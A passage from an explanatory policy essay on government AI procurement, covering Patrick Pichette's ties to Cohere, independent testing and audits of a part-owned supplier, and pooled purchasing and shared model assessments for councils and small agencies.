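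MPs have focused on a more personal conflict, involving Patrick Pichette, the head of Digital Transformation Canada. He used to sit on Cohere's board and worked at Inovia Capital, an investment firm that backs the company. McIntyre (2026), in *MPs grill Patrick Pichette over his ties to Cohere*, reports that Conservative MPs asked on 19 November whether he stood to benefit from federal support for Cohere. Pichette said he had left the board when he took the job and had not been in contact with the company since. He said his Inovia investments would go into a blind trust in the following weeks, and that the agency's chief operating officer would make decisions involving Cohere. He acknowledged knowing about the investment talks before he took the post.

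Those steps should limit Pichette's own influence, though a chief operating officer who presumably reports to him is not a fully independent decision-maker. The steps don't affect the government's interest as an owner, which would remain if someone else ran the agency. Digital Transformation Canada also has a mandate to use federal purchasing power to support Canadian technology companies, so favouring a domestic supplier is partly deliberate policy.

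A government can probably assess a company it partly owns well enough if someone outside the government does the testing and publishes the results. For Cohere, Canada could require a peer reviewer from a university or a foreign institute to score unlabelled summaries from several suppliers' models. This would also protect Cohere. Its emphasis on customers' control of their data might make it the best choice for some visa work, but without such a test, outsiders couldn't tell whether the government had chosen it on merit or as a favour.

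Ownership could also help with audits. A government putting in C$1.6 billion could have asked Cohere to keep retired versions of its models for as long as applicants can challenge decisions, or to give federal auditors access to the models' internals, but the announced commitments include neither.

### Pooled buying and shared assessments

A town council or small federal agency can't expect to get GSA's terms. It buys too few licences for a supplier to change its standard contract, and it may not employ anyone who can test a model. Small buyers can get better terms by buying together, and can share the cost of tests that would be the same for all of them, such as tests of how often a model obeys hidden instructions.

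Councils can also pool their cases. If a reliable comparison of decisions with and without summaries needs about 870 past files, ten councils could contribute 87 each. This would work for similar housing claims, but not if the councils had different rules or gave their staff different instructions. They would also need legal authority to share the files.

M-25-22 required GSA to build an online library of standard clauses, negotiated prices and other material about buying AI. Only the executive branch can use it, so a city or state dealing with the same supplier can't see the terms federal negotiators obtained. Opening the clauses to other public buyers would cost little, although suppliers would probably resist publishing the prices.

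Pooling also has risks. If every council uses the same model, a fault in it affects all of them, and a dispute between the supplier and the central buyer could leave them without a service. Keeping at least two suppliers in the agreement would reduce that risk, but the discounts would be smaller. A shared assessment can also falsely reassure a council that adopts its conclusion without checking that its own staff use the model as the assessment assumed.

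The main problem with the one-dollar offers was that GSA signed before anyone had named a use, and pooled buying could easily repeat this. But a central buyer can agree on prices, testing rights and notice periods without committing any department to buy. Each department would place an order for a named use, which would take effect only after the department had completed its assessment. For staff licences, the first order could cover everyday writing and exclude client files until the department had assessed their use. An unfavourable assessment would stop the order before the department owed anything, and the other buyers could keep their agreement.
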